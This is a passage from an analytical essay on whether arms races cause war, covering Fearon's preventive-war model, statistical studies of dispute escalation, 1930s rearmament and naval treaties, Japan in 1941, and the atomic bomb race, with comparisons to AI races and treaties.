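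The political scientist Miller (2025) calls this view "laughably simplistic". He follows John Vasquez, who sees arms races as one of several steps by which governments make war more likely. Each build-up deepens mistrust, strengthens hardliners at home and leaves leaders with fewer peaceful options. Miller also points out that states rarely start an arms race when relations are good.

Both theories could be right, about different kinds of rival. A rival that arms out of fear becomes more dangerous if a government arms against it, while one that wants conquest, as Hitler's Germany did, becomes more dangerous if the government doesn't. Governments often have to choose before they know which kind they face, and both kinds might build the same new weapons.

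### Fighting before the balance shifts

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should both prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it could expect to win by fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained why they might fail to reach one even if they agreed on who was stronger and understood each other's aims. If one state is growing stronger, they face a commitment problem, because that state will soon be able to demand more and the other may not trust its promise not to.

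In his model, two states dispute something that is worth 1 a year to a state that holds all of it. Each year the rising state demands a share, and the declining state accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on. The rising state would win a war this year with probability q1, and a war in any later year with the higher probability q2. Anything that comes a year later counts only d times as much, and war costs the declining state c. The argument has three steps:

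1. Holding everything for ever is worth 1 + d + d² + …, which equals 1/(1 − d). Fighting now is therefore worth (1 − q1)/(1 − d) − c to the declining state.
2. Next year the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war. This leaves the declining state with what fighting would be worth by then, (1 − q2)/(1 − d) − c.
3. The most that the rising state can offer now is everything for this year, which is worth 1. Peace is then worth 1 + d × [(1 − q2)/(1 − d) − c].

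War pays if the value in step 1 is greater than the value in step 3. Multiplying both by 1 − d and simplifying gives Fearon's condition:

d × q2 − q1 > c × (1 − d)²

Suppose q1 is 0.4, q2 is 0.9 and d is 0.9. The formula then stops working once c is above 1, because fighting next year would be worth less than nothing to the declining state, and under step 2 it would hand over more than everything. The left side is 0.41 and the right side is 0.01 × c, so by the formula war is better than peace if it costs less than 41 times a year's value of what is disputed, even though holding the whole of it for ever is worth only 10 times a year's value. Since the rising state can take no more than everything, peace is worth 1 to the declining state and fighting now is worth 6 − c. War is therefore better only if it costs less than five years' value.

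That is still half of everything at stake, and the declining state would accept that loss only because the shift is permanent. Suppose it would lose three years' value by going to war. Fighting is then worth 3 to it, and peace is worth 1. But if the old balance returned after one year, the state could expect to get back 30% of what is disputed from then on. Peace would be worth about 3.4, so the state would do better to wait. It would also do better to wait if its rival's advantage lasted two years, but not if it lasted three.

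The speed of the shift also matters. If the rising state's chance of winning rose by 2.5 percentage points a year, from 40% to 90% over 20 years, the rising state could offer enough each year to keep the declining state from fighting. A sudden shift is dangerous because one year of concessions cannot make up for what the declining state is about to lose.

The losses from a nuclear war would probably far exceed the value of everything in dispute, and in the model such a war is never worthwhile, however large the shift. This holds even if national survival is at stake, since a nuclear war would endanger that too. However, a government might expect an attack to stay limited. If a nuclear war would destroy 100 years' value and the attack had a 3% chance of causing one, the expected loss would be 3 years' value. In the example, the attack would be worthwhile as long as its other losses came to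 less than 2 years' value. Nuclear weapons discourage preventive war only if the attacker takes the risk of retaliation seriously.

Fearon emphasises that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. The rising state might ease this fear by giving up some of its new strength or letting its rival gain as much. European powers sometimes did this with territory, which they called compensation.

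### Germany's fear of Russia

Preventive motives for war seem to have been common among the great powers. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between them from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because they feared Russia's growing military strength. A stronger Russia could support the Slavs of the Balkans more aggressively, which might break up Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia could have promised to limit this support, but nobody would have had reason to believe the promise.

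Fearon does not think the fear of Russia produced the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and their fear made them more willing to take that gamble. An article in Military Strategy Magazine puts less weight on the arms race as a cause of the war. In its account, the great powers' attempts to deter and intimidate one another drove the race.

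Pre-emption seems to have mattered less. In Fearon's model, no peaceful settlement can hold if striking first improves a state's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. He finds no sign that leaders in 1914 thought the advantage was that great, although they did believe it was large. Powell (2006) argues that pre-emptive and preventive war have the same basic mechanism, so a belief that striking first is an advantage may make a coming shift in power more dangerous.

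### What the counts show

Researchers have mostly tested these theories by counting disputes between states, such as threats or clashes, and checking whether they became wars more often when both sides had been arming. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending had grown before the dispute, multiplied the two rates, and counted an arms race if the result was high enough. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

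Diehl (1983), in a paper also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not reproduce this result. Most of the effect disappeared when he used his own measure and a revised list of major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried different combinations of measures and lists. In every combination, disputes were more likely to become wars after an arms race, though the effect was much smaller than Wallace's. Miller has since run a similar test on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, counting a confrontation as a war if at least 1,000 people died.

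| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Diehl's percentages are similar to the later ones, but 13 arms races are too few to rule out chance. The gap in Sample's larger set would arise by chance only about once in 3,000 times if the disputes were independent. But the same countries appear repeatedly, so the disputes are not fully independent and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Miller is still revising his measure of build-ups and warns against using it uncritically.

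Leaving Wallace aside, an arms race seems to make a dispute two or three times as likely to become a war. This counts against the simple version of deterrence theory, in which disputes between heavily arming states should be less likely to become wars. But about three-quarters or more of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, which counts against the view that an arms race must end in war. Most wars also began without an arms race, including 180 of the 200 in Miller's data.

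### Why the results depend on the method

Some of the effect Wallace found came from how he coded his data. He multiplied the two countries' growth rates, which can make one country's build-up look like a race. If one side's spending grows by 30% a year and the other's by 3%, the product is 90, about the same as if both grew by 9.5%. Wallace also split the world wars into pairs of countries. If three states fight three others, one war can count as nine cases. He also included some pairs that began fighting after the wider war had begun, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945.

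Sample's reply to this criticism is fairly convincing. She removed the disputed pairs from the world wars, and her findings hardly changed. She also found that many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had coded as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years, so an arms race may still end in war after a dispute during it has passed peacefully.

This also means that none of these percentages is the share of arms races that end in war. If each dispute during a race has a 20% chance of becoming a war, independently of the others, a race with five disputes has a 67% chance of ending in war. But a race that deters every dispute does not appear in the data.

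Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this second problem by identifying arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 separately from disputes, so a race could count even if no dispute followed. They still found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. This is probably the best statistical evidence against the idea that arms races usually deter.

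Hostility may cause both the arming and the war, and this is harder to rule out. In a hypothetical set of 300 disputes, 80 are between bitter rivals and 220 are between milder ones. An arms race precedes 40 of the first group and 20 of the second. Whether or not there was an arms race, a quarter of the disputes between bitter rivals become wars, as do 5% of those between milder rivals. Wars then follow 11 of the 60 disputes after an arms race (18%) and 20 of the other 240 (8%). These figures are much like Sample's and Miller's, even though arms races have no effect in this example.

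Gibler and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing rivals with other rivals, and by modelling how disputes arise separately from how they become wars. But some rivalries are much more bitter than others. Nioutsikos proposes tracking how the intensity of a single rivalry changes to find the build-ups that really were races, and uses Greece and Turkey as the example. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) wanted researchers to test whether arms races lead to war directly, indirectly or not at all, which simple counts of disputes can't settle.

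The data on military spending also have gaps and errors that threaten the validity of existing findings, according to *Measuring Arms* (Barnum, Fariss and colleagues, 2025). Even accurate spending figures would be a crude measure of a race in quality, because a country might pull ahead without spending more.

In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) study what happens after a country raises its military spending, whether or not a rival does the same. Using data on 161 countries over 75 years, they find no rise in conflict in the next few years. A 12% increase in spending is associated with a fall in the chance of conflict ten years later, equal to about 2% of the usual chance. Benmelech and Monteiro think the true deterrent effect may be larger, since countries often arm because they expect trouble.

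This is weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems, because most of the conflicts were civil wars. For wars between states, the same method shows no clear effect. Among pairs of countries, there is again no significant effect on direct fighting. A reduction appears only when indirect conflict is included, such as helping the other country's enemies, and that result rests on 61 conflicts. Extra military spending by a democracy is associated with less conflict in the long run, and extra spending by an autocracy with slightly more, which fits the view that the effect of arming depends on who is doing it.

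### Whether the nuclear age is different

The largest arms race in history, between the United States and the Soviet Union, did not lead to direct war between them. In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), Sample finds that over the whole period she studies, mutual build-ups made war more likely in disputes between two major states or two minor states, but not in disputes between a major state and a minor one. However, she finds no pattern of escalation among major states after the Second World War.

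Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, and they fit Fearon's model, in which states have no reason to fight, even over a large shift in power, if war would be destructive enough. But Sample found that the pattern also changed substantially in disputes involving minor states, few of which had nuclear weapons. Something else must have changed too, unless the nuclear powers were restraining their smaller allies. Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, disputes the common view that nuclear weapons kept the peace.

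There have been too few disputes to decide between these explanations. If disputes between arming powers still had a 20% chance of becoming wars, ten in a row would end peacefully about 11% of the time. The Cold War disputes also mostly involved the same two opponents.

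## The rearmament race before the Second World War

The arms race that people most often cite as leading to war ended in 1939, six years before anyone used a nuclear weapon. For more than a decade before the race began, the leading naval powers had kept their battle fleets within agreed limits, so the period provides evidence about both restraint and arms racing.

### Naval limits that held for fourteen years

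After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. When the Washington Naval Conference opened in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 finished or half-built American battleships and battlecruisers. He also named the ships he wanted Britain and Japan to scrap in return. The treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each country's largest warships, known as capital ships. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

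Japan had accepted a fleet 60% as large as America's. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought this could favour Japan because the Americans would have to cut their fleet too. With its much larger economy, the United States could have outbuilt Japan by far more in an open race. The signatories also promised not to add bases or fortifications in much of the Pacific. Arms Control Wonk (2012) quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann, who thought the treaty gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters". Without bases near Japan, the larger American fleet could not easily fight there, although Japan's smaller fleet could not safely cross the ocean to attack America either.

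The treaty had no inspectors. Governments had to tell one another when they began and finished a replacement ship and how big it was. Otherwise they relied on naval attachés, published budgets and the difficulty of hiding a battleship during the years it took to build. This worked well for counting ships but less well for checking their tonnage. Japan and Italy built cruisers well above the agreed 10,000 tons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which studies the treaty as a precedent, notes that several parties broke it in spirit or outright.

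The limits also shifted competition from battleships to large cruisers, because in 1922 the powers had capped the size of cruisers but not their number. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed this gap for the three largest navies by limiting cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It allowed Japan about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Many Japanese officers thought they needed at least 70% in heavy cruisers, and they blamed civilian politicians for conceding. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through.

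The Japanese army seized Manchuria the next year, and by 1934 opponents of the treaties controlled the navy. Japan demanded naval equality with Britain and the United States. They refused, and Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan's aims had changed, though the naval balance had not turned against it. Katō's bargain had suited a government that mainly wanted safety in its own waters.

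### Who armed, and how fast

The historian Joseph Maiolo covers the whole race in *Cry Havoc* (2010). Four other historians and a political scientist debate the book with him in Trachtenberg, Horowitz and colleagues (2011), *Roundtable Review of Joseph Maiolo. Cry Havoc*. Maiolo begins with the Soviet Union, whose leaders feared encirclement by capitalist states and built up a huge arms industry from the late 1920s. Germany had begun to rearm in 1928, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. After Hitler took power in 1933, he used the Soviet build-up as an excuse to rearm much faster.

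The military's share of German output rose from 1% in 1933 to 10% in 1935 and 20% in 1938, according to the economic historian Adam Tooze, whose figures appear in Times Higher Education's *Hitler's American dream*. Other estimates show a smaller rise, from 3% in 1933 to 17% in 1938. By either estimate, the spending was extraordinary for peacetime. Writing about European defence in 2025, Tooze noted that the major powers rarely spent more than 3 to 5% before 1914.

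In March 1935 Hitler announced conscription and acknowledged that Germany had an air force. Three months later Britain signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which allowed Germany a surface fleet 35% as large as Britain's and a larger share of submarines. British leaders hoped to limit a fleet they did not think they could prevent. But in signing, Britain also condoned a breach of the Treaty of Versailles, and it had not consulted France. The agreement barely restrained Germany, because the German navy was so small that it needed years to reach the limit. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, when he was already planning a very large navy to use against Britain.

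Stalin was just as cynical about naval limits. In 1937 he signed a naval treaty with Britain in exchange for help in building his fleet. Maiolo, drawing on Russian archives, reports that Stalin expected the system of limits to collapse soon, so he gave up nothing by signing. The British made sure to hand over only second-rate technology.

Britain and France launched large rearmament programmes of their own in 1935 and 1936. In Tooze's view, Britain rearmed slowly on purpose because it was relying on a healthy economy and advanced naval and air forces. Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from 1937, hoped that a strong air force would deter Germany at the lowest cost. Leaders in London, Paris and Washington also feared that matching the dictators' arms would require so much state control that their countries would become totalitarian. Britain still spent only about 8% of its output on its forces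 in 1938. By the eve of war, according to David Stevenson, one of Maiolo's reviewers, the share was above 20% in Germany, France and Britain.

Germany had started rearming early and reached its limits before its rivals did. Rees and Tooze trace its build-up in an interview. One armaments expert saw that the army's 1936 programme was so large that Germany would have to slow down, stop or go to war by 1939. In late 1938, the regime planned an air force of 20,000 aircraft, which would have taken about a third of national output each year. Germany did not have the steel or the money, and in 1939 it had to cut back just as its rivals were speeding up.

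### The Hossbach memorandum

On 5 November 1937 Hitler met his foreign minister and the heads of the armed forces in Berlin. Wright and Stafford explain in *A Blueprint for World War* that the service chiefs had wanted the meeting because a steel shortage was holding up rearmament. Hitler talked mostly about war. His military adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, wrote a record of the meeting five days later, available in English as GHDI's *Summary of Hitler’s Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services*.

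Hitler first argued that Germany needed more territory in Europe because it could not grow enough food for its people and could not rely on imports while Britain controlled the sea routes. Since other people already lived on that land, he argued, Germany would have to take it by force. He then discussed when and how to do so.

Hitler's latest date for war was 1943 to 1945. After that, he believed, Germany's weapons would be going out of date, its secret designs might have leaked, and the Nazi leaders would be getting old. Above all, "our relative strength would decrease" as the rest of the world rearmed. He would attack Austria and Czechoslovakia sooner if civil strife paralysed the French army or if France became tied down in a war with another country. He thought such a war might come as early as 1938, through a conflict with Italy in the Mediterranean.

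Field Marshal Blomberg, the war minister, and General Fritsch, the army commander, repeatedly warned that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies. Fritsch said that even if France were fighting Italy, it would still have superior forces on Germany's western border. Hitler replied that he was convinced Britain would stay out, and that France was therefore unlikely to fight.

The belief that time was running out explains Hitler's deadline much better than it explains his decision to attack. Fearon's condition for preventive war applies to a state that expects a stronger rival to take something from it. But Hitler told his commanders that other countries were arming because they expected Germany to attack them. If he had given up conquest, Germany's falling relative strength would have mattered much less. A promise from Britain never to exploit its growing power would not have satisfied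 him, because he wanted other people's land.

Historians have questioned how far to trust the document. History Learning's *The Hossbach Memorandum* reports A. J. P. Taylor's view that it is misleading evidence, and Timothy Mason's that Hitler never had a master plan for war. It is certainly a poor guide to when events would happen. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 although France was neither in civil war nor fighting Italy, and the general war came at least four years before Hitler's latest date. The document is better evidence of how he reasoned, since he argued again in 1939 and in 1940–41 that time was against Germany. However, warning nervous generals that delay was dangerous was also a good way to win them over, and Talbot Imlay, another of Maiolo's reviewers, points out that Hitler often suited his message to his audience.

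### Japan's choice in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and was unable to win but unwilling to withdraw. In July 1940, after the fall of France, the US Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70%. A year later Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's assets in the United States, which in practice cut off its supply of American oil. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last two years at most.

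Japan's leaders therefore had two reasons to think they had to decide soon. The fleet could not sail without oil, and new American ships would soon leave it heavily outnumbered. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% in 1944. Many naval planners believed that fighting power rose with the square of a fleet's size. By that rule, Japan would fall from about half of America's fighting power (0.7 × 0.7) to less than a tenth (0.3 × 0.3).

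Japan could withdraw from China, as Washington wanted, or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, which its leaders thought would mean war with Britain and the United States. The chief of the naval staff, Nagano Osami, compared the country to a patient who might die in an operation but would certainly decline without one. Few of his colleagues could explain how Japan would win a long war. Japan's leaders chose to attack in December 1941 because they thought the country would soon be unable to fight at all.

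Japan's aims of conquest mattered too. The United States was not threatening to invade Japan, and the oil was running out only because Japan would not give up its gains in China and Indochina. Wesley Wark complains in the roundtable that Maiolo's account leaves out the Japanese leaders' faith in their martial spirit and racial superiority, and their low opinion of Americans as fighters. These beliefs would have made a desperate gamble look more reasonable.

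Still, Japan fits the theory of preventive war better than Germany does. It expected to lose an empire it already held, and it had no assurance that the United States would stop at one set of demands. Maiolo himself says that Japan's leaders could conceivably have decided otherwise, whereas Hitler was determined to have a war. The United States hoped its measures would restrain Japan, but they also gave Japan a deadline for acting.

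### Did the race cause the war?

Two reviewers in Trachtenberg and colleagues reject the claim in the American subtitle of Maiolo's book, *How the Arms Race Drove the World to War*. Imlay argues that Hitler went to war in 1939 and again in 1941 out of impatience to build an empire. Germany could, for example, have put off invading the Soviet Union and shared control of Europe with Stalin. Wark thinks Hitler willed the war, and that Britain and France fought mainly because they had come to oppose an aggressive Germany on political and moral grounds.

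Maiolo's answer is more modest than his subtitle, which he calls deliberately provocative. He agrees that Hitler's determination made a European war inevitable, but says the arms race decided when it came and who was on each side. Hitler had wanted to fight the Soviet Union in the early 1940s, with Britain on his side. But each crisis he caused in 1938 and 1939 made Britain and France arm faster and work together more closely. He tried to outbuild them after the Munich agreement of September 1938 and failed. Maiolo argues that if Hitler had expected to win the race, he could have left Poland alone for a few years and kept arming.

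The race made Germany's opponents more willing to fight. By the summer of 1939 British and French leaders believed that Germany had reached its peak and that time was on their side. Maiolo doubts that they would have declared war if they had expected to lose.

Marc Trachtenberg has a good objection to this account. In 1938 and 1939 Nazi leaders hoped to postpone a war with Britain and France for several years, and Hermann Göring, who ran the economic plan for rearmament, expected Germany's lead to be "appreciably more favourable" by then. If Germany's leaders expected their lead to grow, they had no reason to hurry. Trachtenberg thinks Hitler went to war because he had taken a political confrontation too far to back down.

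Rees and Tooze offer a way to combine the two sides. Tooze has no doubt that Hitler always intended war, but he also thinks Hitler expected Germany's position to be even worse in 1940–42, partly because American industry stood behind Britain and France. Hitler expected American hostility because by early 1939 he believed the fantasy that a Jewish conspiracy was directing the United States against Germany. He judged the military balance fairly realistically, but believed for ideological reasons that war with these countries was unavoidable.

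The evidence best supports the view that Hitler's aims caused the war and the arms race affected its timing. Maiolo guesses that Germany under its generals would also have rearmed, but that the result would have been a cold war, at least into the early 1940s. Generals such as Blomberg and Fritsch expected a stronger coalition to crush Germany if it attacked.

### The lesson that the democracies armed too late

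Many people draw the opposite lesson from the 1930s, that Britain and France should have armed sooner. Critics made this charge during the war against the "guilty men" who had tried to appease Hitler. Later historians replied that lack of money, a pacifist public and unreliable allies had left these leaders little choice. Others have since answered that such constraints were excuses for a bad policy.

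Earlier rearmament might have deterred Germany or helped to defeat it sooner. Deterrence looks doubtful, because Hitler treated his rivals' arming as a reason to attack sooner, and in September 1939 he went to war with the odds apparently against him. His generals might have been easier to deter, since their objections in 1937 were mostly about French strength. A faster victory is more plausible, though it isn't certain either. Germany defeated France in 1940 with a very risky advance through the Ardennes forest, which could still have surprised a better-armed France.

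The same rearmament that brought the war forward also gave Britain a chance of surviving it. Restraint would have suited Hitler, who wanted other countries to hold back while Germany armed.

### How the 1930s compare with AI

Few writers on AI seem to have compared it in any detail with the rearmament of the 1930s. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner opens his chapter on the free world with a passage from Winston Churchill's interwar essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", but his main evidence comes from the Gulf War. Ferguson compares the present American lead with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Tooze thinks half-remembered images of Nazi rearmament confuse today's debate about European defence, and his warning seems to apply equally to AI.

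People who design AI treaties have made more use of the period. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites the Washington treaty as a precedent because it limited ships that nobody had yet built, using features that others could measure, such as displacement and the width of gun barrels. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, points to the Washington treaty's list of named ships to scrap. The drafters would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they would limit the computing power used to train it.

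Computing power may be the closest equivalent in AI to the tonnage that naval treaties limited, since large data centres are about as hard to hide as shipyards. But it is a less stable measure, because better methods let developers get more from the same computers every year, whereas a 35,000-ton battleship improved only gradually. If efficiency doubled annually, after five years a fixed limit would allow AI that would have needed 32 times as much computing power at the start. The limit would therefore have to keep falling, and the drafters plan to adjust theirs. Leaving an AI treaty would also be more dangerous than leaving a naval one. Japan's departure gave it no sudden advantage, because a battleship took years to build, but a state that resumed AI training might gain a lead within months.

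The comparison with Germany is weak on aims, because neither Washington nor Beijing has a plan like the one Hitler described in 1937, although China does claim Taiwan. The lesson about arming too late applies when a rival has already decided on conquest, and the evidence on Chinese AI policy so far does not show that China has. Japan is a more worrying precedent because its leaders, unlike Hitler, might have chosen differently if they had felt less cornered.

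Leaders in the 1930s also knew what they were racing to build. Tanks, bombers and battleships existed, and governments could estimate from factory plans when a rival would overtake them. Superintelligence does not exist, and nobody can put a reliable date on it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes an early attack less likely. This protection could disappear if one country's AI suddenly began to improve very fast.

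In the 1930s governments ordered weapons that had no civilian use, and the cost put Germany under pressure to go to war or stop rearming. Private companies are building AI in the hope of selling it, and the $650 billion that big American technology firms were expected to invest in 2026 is only about 2% of American output. An AI race can therefore go on for much longer without forcing a government to choose between war and bankruptcy. But a president who wanted to slow it down would have to restrain companies that expect to profit from it.

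Nuclear weapons are probably the most important difference. Hitler gambled on quick victories over his neighbours, and Japan hoped that the United States would tire of a distant war. Both gambles ended in ruin, but only after years of fighting. A leader who attacked a nuclear power today would know beforehand that they could lose everything within hours.

The United States and China buy a great deal from each other, but this is only limited reassurance, since Japan attacked the country that had supplied most of its oil. That trade did not restrain Japan because it expected the supply to stay cut off. American controls on chips resemble the American oil embargo on Japan in denying a rival something it cannot yet make in sufficient quantity. They are much less severe, because China can still get some chips, and a shortage slows its progress in AI but does not keep its navy in port, as a lack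 of oil would have done to Japan's.

The resemblance is closest over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, just as the Dutch East Indies had the oil that Japan needed. Ferguson thinks China's obvious early move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the island's main chipmaker. China might do so without an invasion, by claiming the right to collect customs duties there. Chip factories depend on foreign equipment and engineers, so they are harder to use after a conquest than oilfields. But the United States, which produced plenty of its own oil in 1941, now depends on the Taiwanese factories that China might want to seize.

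## The atomic bomb: the race, the American monopoly and the treaties

In 1939 nobody knew whether an atomic bomb would work, but the first country to build one might have been able to dictate terms to all the others. That makes the bomb a closer parallel to superintelligence than the tanks and battleships of the 1930s. The United States won the race and was the only country with the bomb for four years.

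### The race against a German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea to himself for six years. After two chemists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938, he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped write. It said that "extremely powerful bombs" might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

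In *Are you really in a race?*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield presents the race for the atomic bomb as a warning to people who work on AI. He overstates Einstein's letter to Roosevelt when he says it advocated a Manhattan Project. Einstein asked for regular contact between the government and physicists, a supply of uranium and help with funding. The first government grant was $6,000, and Roosevelt approved a serious effort only in October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American output.

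Germany had dropped out of the race by the time the American effort reached full speed. The historian Mark Walker dates the decision to early 1942, when the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Belfield dates it to June, when Hitler decided against a full programme. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years. Other weapons needed the same materials and workers, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The US Army took charge of the American project that summer.

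The Allies learned this slowly. By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that Germany had a large programme, and in November an American scientific mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, heard the news from a British colleague and resigned. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner whose memoir is one of Belfield's main sources, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for that reason, and officials threatened to deport him if he explained why.

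In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled why his colleagues stayed on the project. Many wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. The government had spent most of $2 billion and would have had trouble justifying that to Congress without a bomb. Fear of Hitler had started the project, but by 1944 these other reasons were enough to keep it going.

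One of Belfield's readers objects that he is judging with hindsight. The reader argues that the scientists could not have known Germany would give up, and that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified a great effort. Belfield largely agrees that they were right to start. His case is stronger for the later period, when better information arrived but changed almost nothing.

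He also guesses that without the wartime sprint the bomb might have come a decade later, after Stalin's death in 1953, when the superpowers might have agreed more easily on controls. This is very speculative. Britain and the Soviet Union had both begun work on a bomb during the war, and it is hard to say how slowly they would have worked if the United States had held back.

### The missile gap

Belfield's other case began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and then launched Sputnik. The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959. A force that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. Ellsberg, then at RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and did not join the pension plan because he doubted he would live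 to collect a pension.

The missile gap did not exist. Ellsberg writes that a new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The declassified estimate from September of that year gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, still well below the American total. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He was bluffing to hide his weakness, and the bluff helped produce a real American build-up. Belfield thinks large missile forces arrived about five years earlier because of the scare. As in 1944, the build-up continued after the mistake came to light.

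Belfield also blames the way Washington revealed the truth. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, described American superiority in a speech, and Belfield presents the Soviet test of the largest bomb ever exploded, nine days later, as part of the response. The test can't have been a response to the speech, because Khrushchev had announced it four days before Gilpatric spoke. The speech more plausibly added to Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba the next year, since everyone now knew that he had few that could reach America from Soviet soil.

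Two false alarms do not show that governments usually exaggerate. Another reader points out that Belfield mentions contrary cases but draws no lesson from them. In September 1949, for instance, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but it had tested one three weeks earlier. Belfield replies that he wanted to add a cautionary example, not to establish which mistake is more common.

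Still, both of his cases show how a false belief can last when secrecy keeps the doubters apart. The Army and Navy disagreed with the Air Force about Soviet missiles in the 1950s, but their dissent had little influence, and the government classified the 1961 estimate above top secret.

### What four years of monopoly won

The American monopoly lasted from August 1945 to August 1949. It is the nearest case in modern history to a decisive lead, but for most of that time the United States had very few bombs. These are the official figures, since declassified:

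| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

The American force was even weaker than these numbers suggest. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the bombs of the late 1940s were stored in pieces, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about thirty aircraft could carry them.

The influence of the American atomic monopoly is hard to find in the disputes of the time, although Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, say that the bomb gave the United States "unparalleled international influence". During the monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent bombers to Britain during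 the blockade, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal kept the city supplied. The monopoly probably reassured western European governments. It may also have discouraged a Soviet attack, though there is little evidence that Stalin was planning one.

The monopoly made Stalin hurry. He ordered a crash programme within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. Belfield says that the Soviet Union caught up in four years only because of its spies. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, thinks the spies saved it a year or two. If he is right, perfect security would have extended the monopoly to 1950 or 1951. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the philosopher Toby Ord expects key ideas to leak even from an AI project as closely guarded as Los Alamos, and concludes that a leader that leaves its safety work until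 just before the end will have very little time to do it.

### Why Washington did not attack

The United States had a classic motive for preventive war because its monopoly was about to end, and a surprising number of people said so. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb plants in a week.

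Truman rejected the idea in public. His government's fullest reasoning, much of it military, is in NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950. NSC-68 argued that an atomic attack would do great damage but probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. An Air Force-led study had reached a similar view in 1949, estimating that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, without breaking the government's hold on the country. The United States had only 50 bombs in 1948, so for most of the monopoly it could not have carried out even this attack.

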